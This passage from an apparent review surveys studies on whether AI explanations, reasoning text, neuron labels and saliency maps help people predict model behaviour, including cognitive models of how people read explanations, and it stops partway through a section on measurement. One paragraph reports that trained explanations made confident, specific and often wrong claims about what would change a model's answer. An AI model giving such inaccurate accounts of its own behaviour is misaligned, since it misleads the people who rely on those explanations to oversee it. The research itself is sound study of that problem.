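In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a study with 28 people. Participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, predicted the model's answer to a follow-up question, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They later did the same while also seeing GPT-4's explanation.

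| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate. People made about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance or practice.

The reasons participants wrote down suggest that they did well when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, and badly when they relied on a plausible detail that did not affect the model's next answer. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred from it how the model would judge police officers.

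### Reading a model's reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, so people may use it to infer what influenced the model. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence in the text affected a later one.

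To find the right answers, they deleted one sentence from the reasoning, left the others in place and had the model write the later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They set the model to always choose its most likely next word, so random variation could not cause the change.

They then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a piece of reasoning about a simple maths problem, with one target sentence and four earlier sentences marked. Exactly one of the four had influenced the target. As a hint, participants saw how the target sentence would have begun without that earlier sentence.

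| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| All questions | 29.0% |
| Reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 | 37.8% |
| Reasoning by Qwen3 | 20.9% |

No participant got more than 48% right. People with a scientific background or more experience of AI did no better, and neither did people who took longer over a question. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, but the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42%), so readers often shared a wrong interpretation. Participants did worse than guessing with Qwen3, so something in the text seems to have led them to choose the wrong sentences.

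The deletion test is narrower than these results might suggest. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The influential sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model would have begun its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find", but it might still have mentioned the 60 metres one sentence later and done the same calculation. A sentence that matters can also fail the test if the problem or another sentence contains the same information.

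The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people cannot trace the influence of single sentences, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model solved the problem. *ReTrace* (2025), a study of interactive displays for reasoning text, used broader questions. Participants had to summarise the model's strategy, find the step at which it became confident and decide whether it had checked its work. These questions test whether people followed the text, so someone could answer them all correctly even if the text was wrong about what determined the model's answer.

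Reasoning text is also used to train other models. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on different versions of the reasoning for questions about when events happened. Three of the four models were most accurate when trained on DeepSeek-R1's unedited reasoning. The researchers then had 25 people rate each version.

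| Version of the reasoning | "I could follow each step" (1 to 5) | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited text from DeepSeek-R1 | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary of that text | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Relevant facts extracted by a program | 4.84 | 2.31 |

Participants rated the version that was usually best for training as the hardest to read, and one of the worst versions for training as the easiest to follow. The experiment varied what small models learned from, not how DeepSeek-R1 itself reasoned, so it does not show that a model has to reason unreadably to perform well. Participants may have found the summaries clearer because the summaries were shorter. They also only gave ratings, and nobody tested whether reading the summaries helped them predict the model's behavior.

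Other researchers have tried to score readability directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores *legibility* from 0 to 4 by whether the user could follow the reasoning, and separately scores *coverage* by whether the text includes every step needed to reach the answer. Reasoning can be legible by this definition even if it is confused or reveals nothing about the answer. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) uses a language model to score legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures length, repetition, changes of direction and whether a weaker model can continue the reasoning from partway through. Neither of the 2026 measures uses human readers, so both would need to be checked against results from people who had read the reasoning.

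### Labels for neurons

A neural network consists of many simple units, often called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its *activation*, in response to an input. A label such as "words about debt" describes what makes a neuron active. Since a network has far too many neurons for people to label by hand, Bills et al. (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the writing and the scoring:

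1. GPT-4 receives passages of text with the neuron's activation on each word, and writes a label.
2. GPT-4 receives only the label and predicts the neuron's activation on each word of a passage.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Suppose a neuron is active on words about debt, and GPT-4 tries two labels:

| Word | Real activation | Predicted from "words about money" | Predicted from "words about debt" |
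|---|---|---|---|
| debt | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| loan | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| salary | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| river | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The first label is too broad, and the word "salary" in the passage lowers its score. Without that word, both labels would have scored 1. The score therefore depends on whether the test passages contain cases that would expose a bad label.

OpenAI's announcement *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model, but that its labels were worse than those people wrote. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a university group's summary of the research, gives an average score of only 0.147 for the neurons in one layer. Searching for combinations of neurons that were easier to label raised that layer's average to 0.718. Scores fell sharply as the labelled network got larger.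 GPT-4 was also worse than people at predicting activations from a label, so a low score could mean that the label was poor, that GPT-4 had used a good label badly, or that no short label would fit the neuron.

A label can also be wrong about what a neuron does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to GPT-4's labels. The neuron had to be active on all text that referred to the concept in its label and on no other text, and it had to play a causal role in how the network handled that concept. Even the labels GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind their labels implied.

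Researchers now often label *features*, which are patterns of activity across many neurons, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. They still commonly have one model write the label and another use it to make predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, proposes testing explanations on people as well, by measuring how much an explanation improves their predictions and how much more often it lets them fix a model's errors. Its third measure is how consistently different people interpret the same explanation, but people can agree on a wrong interpretation, as they did when Levy and colleagues tested them on reasoning text.

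### Asking people which image activates a unit

For networks that process images, researchers can show people examples instead of a label. Zimmermann and colleagues did this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), using a method from *psychophysics*, the branch of psychology that measures perception through many simple judgements. Participants saw images that strongly activated a unit and images that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time, so a unit counts as easier to interpret the further people's accuracy rises above 50%.

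This is a prediction test for one small part of a network. If a unit responds to dogs' snouts, the examples should make it easy to choose between a dog and a bridge. If it responds to snouts, car doors and Gothic windows, people may find no pattern.

The researchers used the test to compare networks that differed in size, design, amount of training data and training method. None of these factors seemed to make the units easier to interpret. Developers who want more interpretable networks therefore probably have to design for it rather than expect it to come with better performance. However, the test assumes that single units represent meaningful things, so it would not detect clear patterns that a larger network could spread across many units.

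The researchers also published people's responses so that others could develop automatic measures. In 2024, Zimmermann and two colleagues introduced one themselves. Their software does the same task, judging which of the new images looks more like the strongly activating examples. They reported that its scores agreed well with the earlier human results and, in a new experiment, predicted how well people would do. They used it to score millions of units and found that networks that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units.

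This is a better reason to replace people with software than finding that the software's answers resemble old data, because the scores also had to predict new results. But it only justifies replacing people on this task. Like Carla, a participant may choose the right image without being able to say what the unit responds to.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes further automatic measures, including how clearly a unit's examples share a common theme and whether they contain several distinct themes. It also compares these measures with human perception in user studies.

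### Whether AI judges answer as human readers do

Researchers who test written explanations increasingly use a language model as the reader. Some have checked its answers against people's, usually with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two judges each answer yes half the time, they will agree on 50% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, kappa is 0.5. The table compares how well people agree with each other to how well they agree with a version of GPT-4. The last two rows come from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which extended the test to news summaries and medical advice.

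| Study | Material | Kappa between people | Kappa between people and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Factual yes/no questions | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Chen and colleagues | Choosing the better of two replies | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Limpijankit and colleagues | News summaries | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Limpijankit and colleagues | Medical advice | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The AI judges agreed with people roughly as well as people agreed with one another. This is a low standard for the choice between replies, because people hardly agreed on it at all. Results also depend on which model is the judge, since an older model that Chen and colleagues tried reached only 0.34 and 0.06 on their two tasks.

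However, these people were not ordinary readers. Chen and colleagues required their annotators to get at least 9 of 11 questions right in a qualifying exam, then told them to infer only what followed from the explanation with the help of common sense. Limpijankit and colleagues had students from their own laboratory check whether points from an explanation appeared in other texts. The researchers assumed that a reader would expect the model to include those points.

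High agreement on such tasks shows that a language model can apply the researchers' rules, but not that it makes the same mistakes as a reader who has no rules. Anna's conclusion about her years in the job does not follow from her attribution, so a careful annotator and a good AI judge would both mark the effect of another year as unsettled, and neither would reveal her mistake.

The comparison with Hong and Roth's participants is more informative because they gave their own best guesses. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same prediction as people in 60% of cases without explanations and 59% with them. The more capable GPT-4.1 averaged 57% agreement across the seven types of follow-up question, with or without explanations. Two judges answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so neither model was a good substitute for these readers, and GPT-4.1 was no better than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

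The AI judges also seemed to benefit far more from explanations than people did. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1, compared with two for people. But the AI judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to answer every question. The table shows how this affected GPT-3.5 Turbo's results in one condition, per 100 questions.

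| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions made | 57 | 91 |
| Correct predictions | 48 | 81 |
| Share of predictions that were correct | 84% | 88% |

The judge made 33 more correct predictions, mainly because it made many more predictions. The explanations may have given it the information it lacked, or may only have led it to answer more of the questions it could have got right without them. Researchers could separate these effects by making the judge answer every question, as people had to.

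Results from AI judges also conflict. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own answers raised the accuracy of AI judges' predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no improvement when five AI judges read explanations from two other models, and suggests that different tasks may explain the disagreement. After further training, the two models' explanations helped the weaker judges but made the stronger ones less accurate. These explanations contained confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change the model's behaviour.

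A developer would adopt the trained explanations after testing them on a weak judge but reject them after testing them on a strong one. The developer would have to test some users to learn which judge they resembled. Even findings that seem sensible may not carry over from AI judges to people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports that rewriting explanations more fluently did not necessarily help an AI judge predict a model's answers, and that quoting the most influential sentence in a fixed template worked better. People may also do better with the template, but they might lose patience with it or misread it in ways the judge did not.

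## Models from cognitive science that predict how people read explanations

A *cognitive model* is a formal model of the mental steps a person takes to reach a judgement. Researchers fit and test these models on human data. An AI judge's answers don't show how people reached theirs, whether or not the two agree. If a cognitive model worked for explanations, a developer could use it to predict which explanations people would misread, and at what step, before showing them to anyone.

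### Comparing the AI's map with one's own

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) present what is, as far as they know, the first mathematical model of how people read AI explanations to be tested on people. It predicts what people conclude from a saliency map about how an AI has labelled a photograph. Like the account of understanding as a match between a mental model and a system, it concerns only whether people expect the right outputs.

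The theory assumes that people who know nothing else about an AI expect it to decide as they would. It also assumes that they compare its saliency map with the maps they would draw to justify each possible label. The more the AI's map resembles their own map for a label, the more likely they think it is that the AI chose that label.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog lying on a sofa, and the AI has labelled it either "dog" or "sofa". Without an explanation, people give "dog" a probability of .7, because they would call it a dog themselves. Then they see a saliency map that mostly highlights the sofa. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, gives their new belief:

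P(label | map, photo) = p(map | label, photo) × P(label | photo) ÷ sum of the same product over all labels

P(label | photo) is the belief before the map, called the *prior*. The other term, the *likelihood*, measures how well the map fits a label:

p(map | label, photo) = λ × e^(−λ × (1 − similarity))

This curve comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who showed in 1987 that people's tendency to treat two things alike falls roughly exponentially as the things become less similar. The decay parameter λ sets how fast it falls and is the only number in the model that researchers have to fit to the data.

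The similarity is a *cosine similarity*, which measures how far two maps highlight the same places:

similarity = sum of (AI's value × person's value) ÷ (√sum of the AI's squared values × √sum of the person's squared values)

The real calculation uses every pixel, but five areas are enough to show how it works:

| Area | AI's map | People's map for "dog" | People's map for "sofa" |
|---|---|---|---|
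| Dog | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Left half of the sofa | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right half of the sofa | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wall | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI's map has a similarity of 0.5 ÷ (1.75 × 1) = 0.29 with the map for "dog" and 2 ÷ (1.75 × 1.41) = 0.81 with the map for "sofa". Rounding these to .3 and .8 and setting λ to 4 gives:

| Label | Prior | Similarity | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Belief after the map |
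|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | .7 | .3 | 0.24 | 0.17 | .24 |
| Sofa | .3 | .8 | 1.80 | 0.54 | .76 |

The map has changed people's minds. With two labels, the calculation also has a shorter form:

odds after the map = odds before × e^(λ × difference between the two similarities)

The odds of "sofa" rise from 0.43 to 0.43 × e^(4 × 0.5), or about 3.2. A map that is equally similar to both of people's own maps would leave the odds unchanged, however accurately it showed what the AI had used. Neither formula includes a term for correctness, so the theory predicts that a false map will persuade people as well as a true one that looks the same.

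### Testing the theory on 89 photographs

Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, of which the AI had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants guessed which of two labels the AI had given each photograph. One was the true label. When the AI was wrong, the other was the label it had given, and when the AI was right, the other was a label it tended to confuse with the true one. A group of 41 people guessed without an explanation, and their guesses supplied the priors. Another 46 guessed with saliency maps. Two further groups outlined the parts of each photograph that mattered for the true label or the other one.

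The researchers' statistical analysis gives these averages for how often people guessed the AI's label:

| | Without a map | With a map | Theory's prediction with a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 86% | 83% | 84% |
| AI wrong | 33% | 47% | 45% |

The maps helped people recognise the AI's mistakes, but people still missed more than half of them. On 33 of the 89 photographs, people guessed less accurately with a map than without one. The theory reproduces the overall pattern even though its formula doesn't include whether the AI was right.

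The results supported all six preregistered hypotheses. People without maps mostly expected the AI to choose the true label, and maps helped more when the AI was wrong. The theory reproduced this difference and predicted people's answers better than three simpler versions of it did.

The most impressive figure is a rank correlation of .86, across the photographs, between how often people guessed the AI's label and how often the theory predicted they would. The researchers did not preregister this analysis. The correlation also partly reflects differences that existed before anyone saw a map, since people already guessed 86% of the AI's correct labels and only 33% of its mistakes. A model that used only the priors and ignored the maps might also correlate highly with people's guesses, but Yang and colleagues do not report that correlation.

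A better test is whether the theory beats this prior-only model. It did, reducing the average squared error by 0.014, with a margin of error from 0.004 to 0.024. That sounds tiny, but the starting error was small as well. The maps changed the share of people who guessed correctly by 8 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points between photographs. From these figures, one can estimate the prior-only model's squared error:

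0.08² + 0.17² = 0.035

The theory therefore reduced the error by about 40%, and its predictions were typically off by about 15 percentage points instead of 19. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because 46 people are too few to measure each photograph's share exactly.

The other two comparisons are weaker evidence for the details of the theory. Replacing cosine similarity with a crude pixel-by-pixel difference raised the error by only 0.005, which kept almost two thirds of the gain. The third alternative replaced Shepard's curve with one that treats very similar and very dissimilar maps alike. That curve is implausible, so it is unsurprising that it did no better than the prior-only model. The experiment did not compare Shepard's curve with other curves that fall steadily, such as a straight line.

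The first assumption is also open to question. In 73% of cases, people without maps expected the AI to choose the true label. Yang and colleagues interpret this as people projecting their own beliefs onto the AI, but people might instead have expected the AI to be accurate. Either would lead to the same answers here, because the photographs were easy for people, who would usually have chosen the right label themselves. Distinguishing them would require photographs that people tend to get wrong.

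The theory also needs human drawings of every photograph for every label, so a developer who wanted to apply it to thousands of images would have to collect more drawings or find software that imitates them. The researchers discarded the drawings of 95 of the 160 people who drew the true label and 8 of the 80 who drew the other one, because these drawings differed too much from the average. They took such differences as a sign of inattention, but some of those people may have sincerely considered other parts of the image important. The exclusion rule they had registered was stricter and would have removed 82% and 65% of the two groups, but applying it hardly changed the results.

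All the maps came from one method, which hides random parts of an image and averages the masks that let the AI keep recognising the label. The theory also predicts a group's average answer. Different people supplied the priors, the drawings and the answers, so the experiment could not test whether any one person compares the AI's map with their own.

### The strategies people use with a list of scores

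In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) modelled how people use explanations that list a score for each input to predict an AI's output. They first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's decisions about cases with five inputs. Depending on the session, students saw no explanation, a feature attribution with bars pointing towards one label or the other, or a simpler *importance* explanation, which showed how strongly each input supported the AI's decision but left out evidence against it.

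The students used four main strategies:

- *Sensitive features*: they picked a few inputs that seemed to matter in general and ignored the rest, as Ben does when he looks only at income and debt.
- *Salient features*: they looked at the inputs with the highest scores in the current case and recalled earlier cases with similar values.
- *Attribution sum*: they added up the evidence for each label, often by comparing the longest bars.
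- *Importance categorisation*: they looked for patterns in the scores alone, such as "if debt matters more than income, it's a refusal".

The last strategy is unreliable because an input's score also depends on its value. Debt can be the most important input in a loan refusal because it is high, or in an approval because it is low.

The researchers turned these strategies into formulas using *instance-based learning*, a theory that people decide by recalling similar cases from the past. Its two main equations are:

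similarity = e^(−α × distance + activation)

activation = −0.5 × ln(time since the person saw the case)

The distance depends only on the inputs that the strategy uses, and α sets how sharply people distinguish between cases. Activation falls as a memory gets older, and each person forgets any case whose activation is below their own threshold. The probability that a person predicts a label is the total similarity of the remembered cases that have that label, divided by the total for all remembered cases.

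Suppose Ben assesses a new applicant by recalling two earlier ones, and his α is 20:

| Earlier decision | Distance | Time since Ben saw it | Activation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.10 | 4 | −0.69 | 0.068 |
| Loan | 0.05 | 25 | −1.61 | 0.074 |

He predicts a loan with probability 0.074 ÷ (0.068 + 0.074) = 0.52. The applicant who got a loan resembles the new one more closely, but he remembers the refusal better because it was more recent. If his threshold were −1.5, he would have forgotten the loan and would predict a refusal with probability 1.

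In CoAX, attribution sum requires no memory when the attribution is on the screen. CoAX adds the scores and converts the total into a probability. When people see only importance scores, or no explanation, CoAX models them as working out from memory which way each input shifts the prediction.

### How well CoAX matches people

To test CoAX, the researchers recruited 335 people online. Participants practised on ten cases in each of two sessions, then predicted the AI's output for 18 cases with an explanation and 18 without, except for one group that never saw explanations. Each person worked on only one subject, which was wine quality, people's incomes or types of forest. The researchers then found the strategy and settings that best fitted each set of 18 answers.

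People who could see an attribution all fell under attribution sum. Once it was hidden, only 32% to 65% continued to use that strategy, depending on the subject, and the rest went back to a few favourite inputs. Importance explanations produced more variety:

| Strategy with importance scores on the screen | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Attribution sum | 37–39% |
| Sensitive features | 22–35% |
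| Salient features | 18–37% |
| Importance categorisation | 3–7% |

These shares exclude the 14% of participants whose answers best fitted random guessing. The researchers inferred the strategies from people's answers and did not ask this larger group how they had reasoned. If someone used a strategy that none of the 20 students had mentioned, CoAX would still assign them one from its list.

The results suggest that leaving out the evidence against a decision makes an explanation harder to use. For forests, people predicted 95% of the outputs correctly with attributions and 62% with importance scores. But an attribution can reveal the answer. With the explanations hidden, people who had practised with attributions got 57% right, compared with 58% for people who had never seen an explanation. For incomes, the figures were 80% and 68%, so some people may have learned something lasting.

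Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared CoAX with three kinds of machine learning software. The table gives two measures of how badly each fits people's answers, so lower is better. The *log-loss* is the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the person's actual answer), and random guessing scores 0.69. The Bayesian information criterion, or *BIC*, also penalises a model for having more adjustable settings.

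| | Log-loss: no explanation | Importance | Attribution | BIC: no explanation | Importance | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 27.7 | 27.4 | 26.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 26.7 | 27.0 | 22.3 |
| Small neural network | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 27.7 | 27.4 | 21.3 |
| CoAX | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 26.0 | 25.8 | 25.7 |

CoAX has the lowest log-loss in every condition. With attributions, it typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 73%, compared with 65% for the neural network. But two rivals have lower, and therefore better, printed BIC values for attributions (21.3 and 22.3, against 25.7 for CoAX), even though the paper marks CoAX as the best.

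The explanation may be an error in the table. For 18 answers, the standard formula is:

BIC = number of settings × ln(18) + 2 × 18 × log-loss

With two settings, the neural network gets 2 × 2.89 + 36 × 0.43 = 21.3, which matches the printed figure. All the other software figures also follow from the formula. Each CoAX strategy has three adjustable settings, which would give 3 × 2.89 + 36 × 0.31 = 19.8, better than either rival. The printed 25.7 would require about five settings. CoAX may therefore have the best score, but the printed table does not show it.

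BIC also doesn't penalise CoAX for choosing among several strategies after seeing a person's answers. This gives CoAX an advantage when each choice is based on only 18 answers.

### How much of the match is a prediction

The researchers also created virtual participants who use the strategies in the same proportions as real people. They report that the average scores of virtual and real participants correlated at .988. They took the settings and the proportions from the same people whose scores they compared, so the correlation shows that CoAX can reproduce the results it was fitted to, but not that it could predict the scores of new people.

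The comparison is more demanding in some respects, because the strategies came from 20 students who were not in the larger study, and the virtual participants' settings came from one set of distributions for all three subjects. The paper does not include stricter tests, such as fitting CoAX to each person's first session and predicting the second, or fitting it to two subjects and predicting the third.

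A high correlation also doesn't require the scores to be equal. These are the averages the researchers give for the income cases:

| Explanation | Real participants | Virtual participants |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution, on the screen | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| Importance, on the screen | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| Attribution, hidden | 79.7% | 73.4% |
| Importance, hidden | 73.7% | 69.3% |
| None | 68.4% | 60.5% |

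The virtual participants' scores ranked the five conditions in the same order as real people's scores, but were lower in every condition. A developer who used the simulation only to choose the better format would still have chosen correctly. But a bank that required 80% of predictions to be correct would have rejected the attribution, even though real people exceeded 80% when they saw it.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also simulated experiments they had not run. In one, they varied the number of inputs from one to nine. As the number grew, the virtual participants predicted the AI less accurately without explanations but more accurately with attributions. Real people may find nine attribution bars more tiring to read than three, and CoAX's formula for adding scores does not account for effort. The researchers present these results as hypotheses for later studies to test.

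### Choosing between rules and weights

The same team included effort in another model, CoXAM. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two kinds of global explanation. One gave the weights of a formula, like the one Anna's bank uses, and the other was a decision tree, a set of if-then rules with thresholds. Both were simplified stand-ins for a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms from six inputs. In the main experiment, each matched the network's output on 90% of the cases.

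They again started by listening to students, this time 24 of them. To predict an output from weights, some students did rough arithmetic, while others remembered only the direction of each input's effect and judged its strength by eye. With rules, students followed the branches of the tree. The researchers also asked them to change one input to reverse the AI's decision. With weights, some worked backwards through the formula, as Anna could by noticing that she needs 3 more points and that each 1,000 euros of debt takes away 3. Others adjusted an input by feel. With rules, students moved an input across a threshold. With either explanation, some repeated a change they had made before, which is quick but often fails on a new case.

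In CoXAM, a strategy's value depends on both its accuracy and the time it takes:

value = probability of a correct answer − cost per second × expected time

Suppose judging the inputs by eye is right 75% of the time and takes 11.1 seconds, while following the rules is right 73% of the time and takes 9.1 seconds. With a penalty of 2 percentage points per second, the values are .75 − .222 = .528 and .73 − .182 = .548, so CoXAM selects the rules. The times are the model's own estimates for the wine cases, but the accuracies and the penalty are invented. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) also considers effort. It proposes a theory of which algorithms people can keep in mind with little effort, and emphasises that an algorithm must be simple for a person, which differs from being simple to compute.

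CoXAM also models forgetting. Weights or thresholds that a person has used often and recently are easier to recall, and someone who has forgotten a threshold may take the wrong branch.

The main experiment had 340 participants. Each saw weights, rules or a mixture of the two, made 40 predictions and then tried to reverse 40 decisions. Rules were useful mainly while people could see them. For mushrooms, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% when the rules disappeared, and for wines from 74.8% to 63.9%. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. The better explanation also depended on the subject:

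| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for wines, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Predict the output for mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Reverse the decision for wines | 26.8% | 43.6% |

On the mushroom data, the researchers found no significant difference in how well people reversed decisions. They suggest that rules suited this data because its patterns were less linear and its decision tree was slightly smaller.

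CoXAM's average scores correlated with people's at .91 for predicting outputs and .72 for reversing decisions. As with CoAX, the researchers had fitted its settings to the same participants. For predictions, CoXAM beat the machine learning stand-ins on likelihood in every case and on BIC, where lower is better, in all but one. The exception was the mushroom data with rules, where CoXAM scored 52.5 and a copy of the decision tree that made occasional random mistakes scored 47.1.

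The comparison for reversing decisions is less convincing. The researchers adjusted three settings for each person, but the printed BIC values include no penalty for them. With a penalty for all three, CoXAM would do worse in four of the six conditions than a simple rival that chooses inputs by their overall importance to the AI. One of the settings controls how far people move an input and may not affect which input they choose. Penalizing only the other two settings would leave CoXAM narrowly ahead in all six conditions.

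CoXAM's account of people's strategies also needs independent evidence. It attributes about 43% of the attempts to reverse decisions with rules to people repeating an earlier change, but nobody observed them doing this. A small neural network inside CoXAM selects the strategies, after training on four other datasets that stand in for people's experience. If that training made its selections unrealistic, the inferred strategies could be wrong even where CoXAM's scores match people's.

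### Seeing, comprehending and interpreting

CoAX and CoXAM take it for granted that people can read the display. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, start one step earlier. Their model, CUE, divides the reading of an explanation into three stages, each of which depends on a different property:

| Stage | Property of the explanation | Problem with a coloured loan form |
|---|---|---|
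| Perception | Legibility: the reader can make out its parts | Two shades of red look the same |
| Comprehension | Readability: the reader can process its content | The reader doesn't know that darker means more influential |
| Interpretation | Interpretability: the reader can draw conclusions about the AI | The reader thinks each year in the job costs a point |

CUE is useful for locating a problem. Anna's mistake occurred at the third stage, so clearer colours would not have corrected it. But CUE has no equations and cannot predict how many people will fail at each stage.

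Labarta and colleagues tested heatmaps in three colour schemes with 455 people, 78 of whom reported a visual impairment, usually colour blindness. Participants used the heatmaps to judge whether the AI had labelled each of 16 images correctly. They were right 51.4% of the time on average, barely better than guessing, although their confidence averaged 73%. The colour scheme made no significant difference to accuracy. People with impaired vision reported less confidence and more effort than the others, and these differences were larger with a scheme designed for colour-blind readers than with an ordinary red and blue one.

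The researchers conclude that the results validate CUE. They treat effort ratings as evidence about perception, confidence ratings as evidence about comprehension, and accuracy as evidence about interpretation. But someone who dislikes the task may report both high effort and low confidence, whichever stage caused the trouble. CUE also implies that people who have trouble seeing a map should eventually interpret it less well. Accuracy did not fall, but it hardly could have, because everyone was close to chance. A better test would use a task that most people can do, blur the map for some of them, and check whether those people first lose track of its parts and then draw wrong conclusions.

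### Stand-ins without a theory of the reader

Researchers can also simulate users with machine learning, by training software to produce an answer from explanations without specifying any mental steps. According to Yang and colleagues, Valerie Chen and others trained such software in 2021 to connect explanations with correct answers, but compared its results with human data from other laboratories only in general terms. The output of an earlier neural network by Yang's own group correlated only weakly with people's judgements.

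Yang and colleagues object that this approach uses one black box to explain another. If the software stops matching people on a new kind of explanation, researchers cannot easily find out why. A cognitive model yields more specific predictions, which an experiment could prove wrong. If CoAX is right, for example, people who rely on remembered cases should predict less accurately after a long break, while people who add up visible scores should not.

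The stand-ins in the CoAX study were fairly weak competitors, however. Each learned the AI's decisions from ten practice cases, and the researchers used the person's answers only to adjust its settings. Without an explanation on the screen, the neural network and the nearest-neighbour software did better than people. With attributions, all three stand-ins did worse than people, probably because ten cases were too few to learn to add the scores, a rule that was built into CoAX. Neither this comparison nor the one with CoXAM included software trained on the answers of hundreds of other people, which might predict a new person's answers better than either cognitive model.

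Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that a language model could help select strategies inside a cognitive model. They don't think it should replace the cognitive model, since it may imitate people's answers without reaching them the way people do.

### What the models can predict, and for whom

The tested predictions cover a narrow range of situations. Yang and colleagues predict which of two labels a group will choose after seeing a saliency map. CoAX predicts which of two labels people will choose when a case has five inputs. For cases with six inputs, CoXAM also predicts which input people will change. None of these models has been tested on paragraphs of text, and none predicts whether a loan officer will overrule bad advice.

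The participants were also unusually good at reading the explanations, because both studies excluded people who failed questions about the display. CoAX excluded 165 people, a third of those recruited, and CoXAM excluded 300, almost half. This makes sense for studying how people reason with explanations they can read. But a bank cannot exclude applicants who misread its letter, and it may most need to predict those applicants' mistakes. The strategies in both models came from university students, so experts and older people may use different ones.

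Bin Rawshan and colleagues warn against replacing user studies with CoAX. They intend it for forming hypotheses, and say researchers still need real participants to draw firm conclusions. They also want the strategies to come from people like the intended users, because developers may reason differently. Because CoAX leaves out trust, satisfaction and the effects of changing an input, explanations designed only to improve its scores could get worse in those respects.

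None of the strategies in CoAX would produce Anna's mistake, but researchers could add one in which people divide their score for years in job by the number of years. If other applicants reasoned this way, someone with one year in the job would get −3 and expect to lose 3 points a year. Someone with six years would get +2, because six is above the average of four, and would correctly expect another year to help. If applicants with six years also expected to lose points by staying, Anna's mistake would need a different explanation.

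## What a validated measure of understanding would require

A cognitive model that predicts people's test scores is of little use to a developer unless a high score shows that people understand the AI. A score would have to meet at least eight requirements to count as a validated measure of understanding.

| Requirement | What Anna's bank would need |
|---|---|
| An agreed construct | A written definition of what applicants should understand about the model |
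| A comparable scale | Scores that mean the same in its own study as in another bank's |
| Reliability | Nearly the same score if an applicant took the test again |
| Validity against other measures | Scores that agree with other tests of understanding more than with ratings of satisfaction |
| Norms | Typical scores for applicants, loan officers and auditors |
| Prediction | An estimate of how well people will understand a letter that nobody has tested |
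| A link to failures | Evidence that officers with high scores catch more of the model's mistakes |
| Resistance to gaming | Scores that still mean something once developers write letters to raise them |

No published instrument seems to meet all eight.

### Deciding what to measure

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists have worked on for over fifty years, since concepts such as ideology and democracy are also abstract and contested. They adapt a framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, which separates four levels. Here it is applied to the bank:

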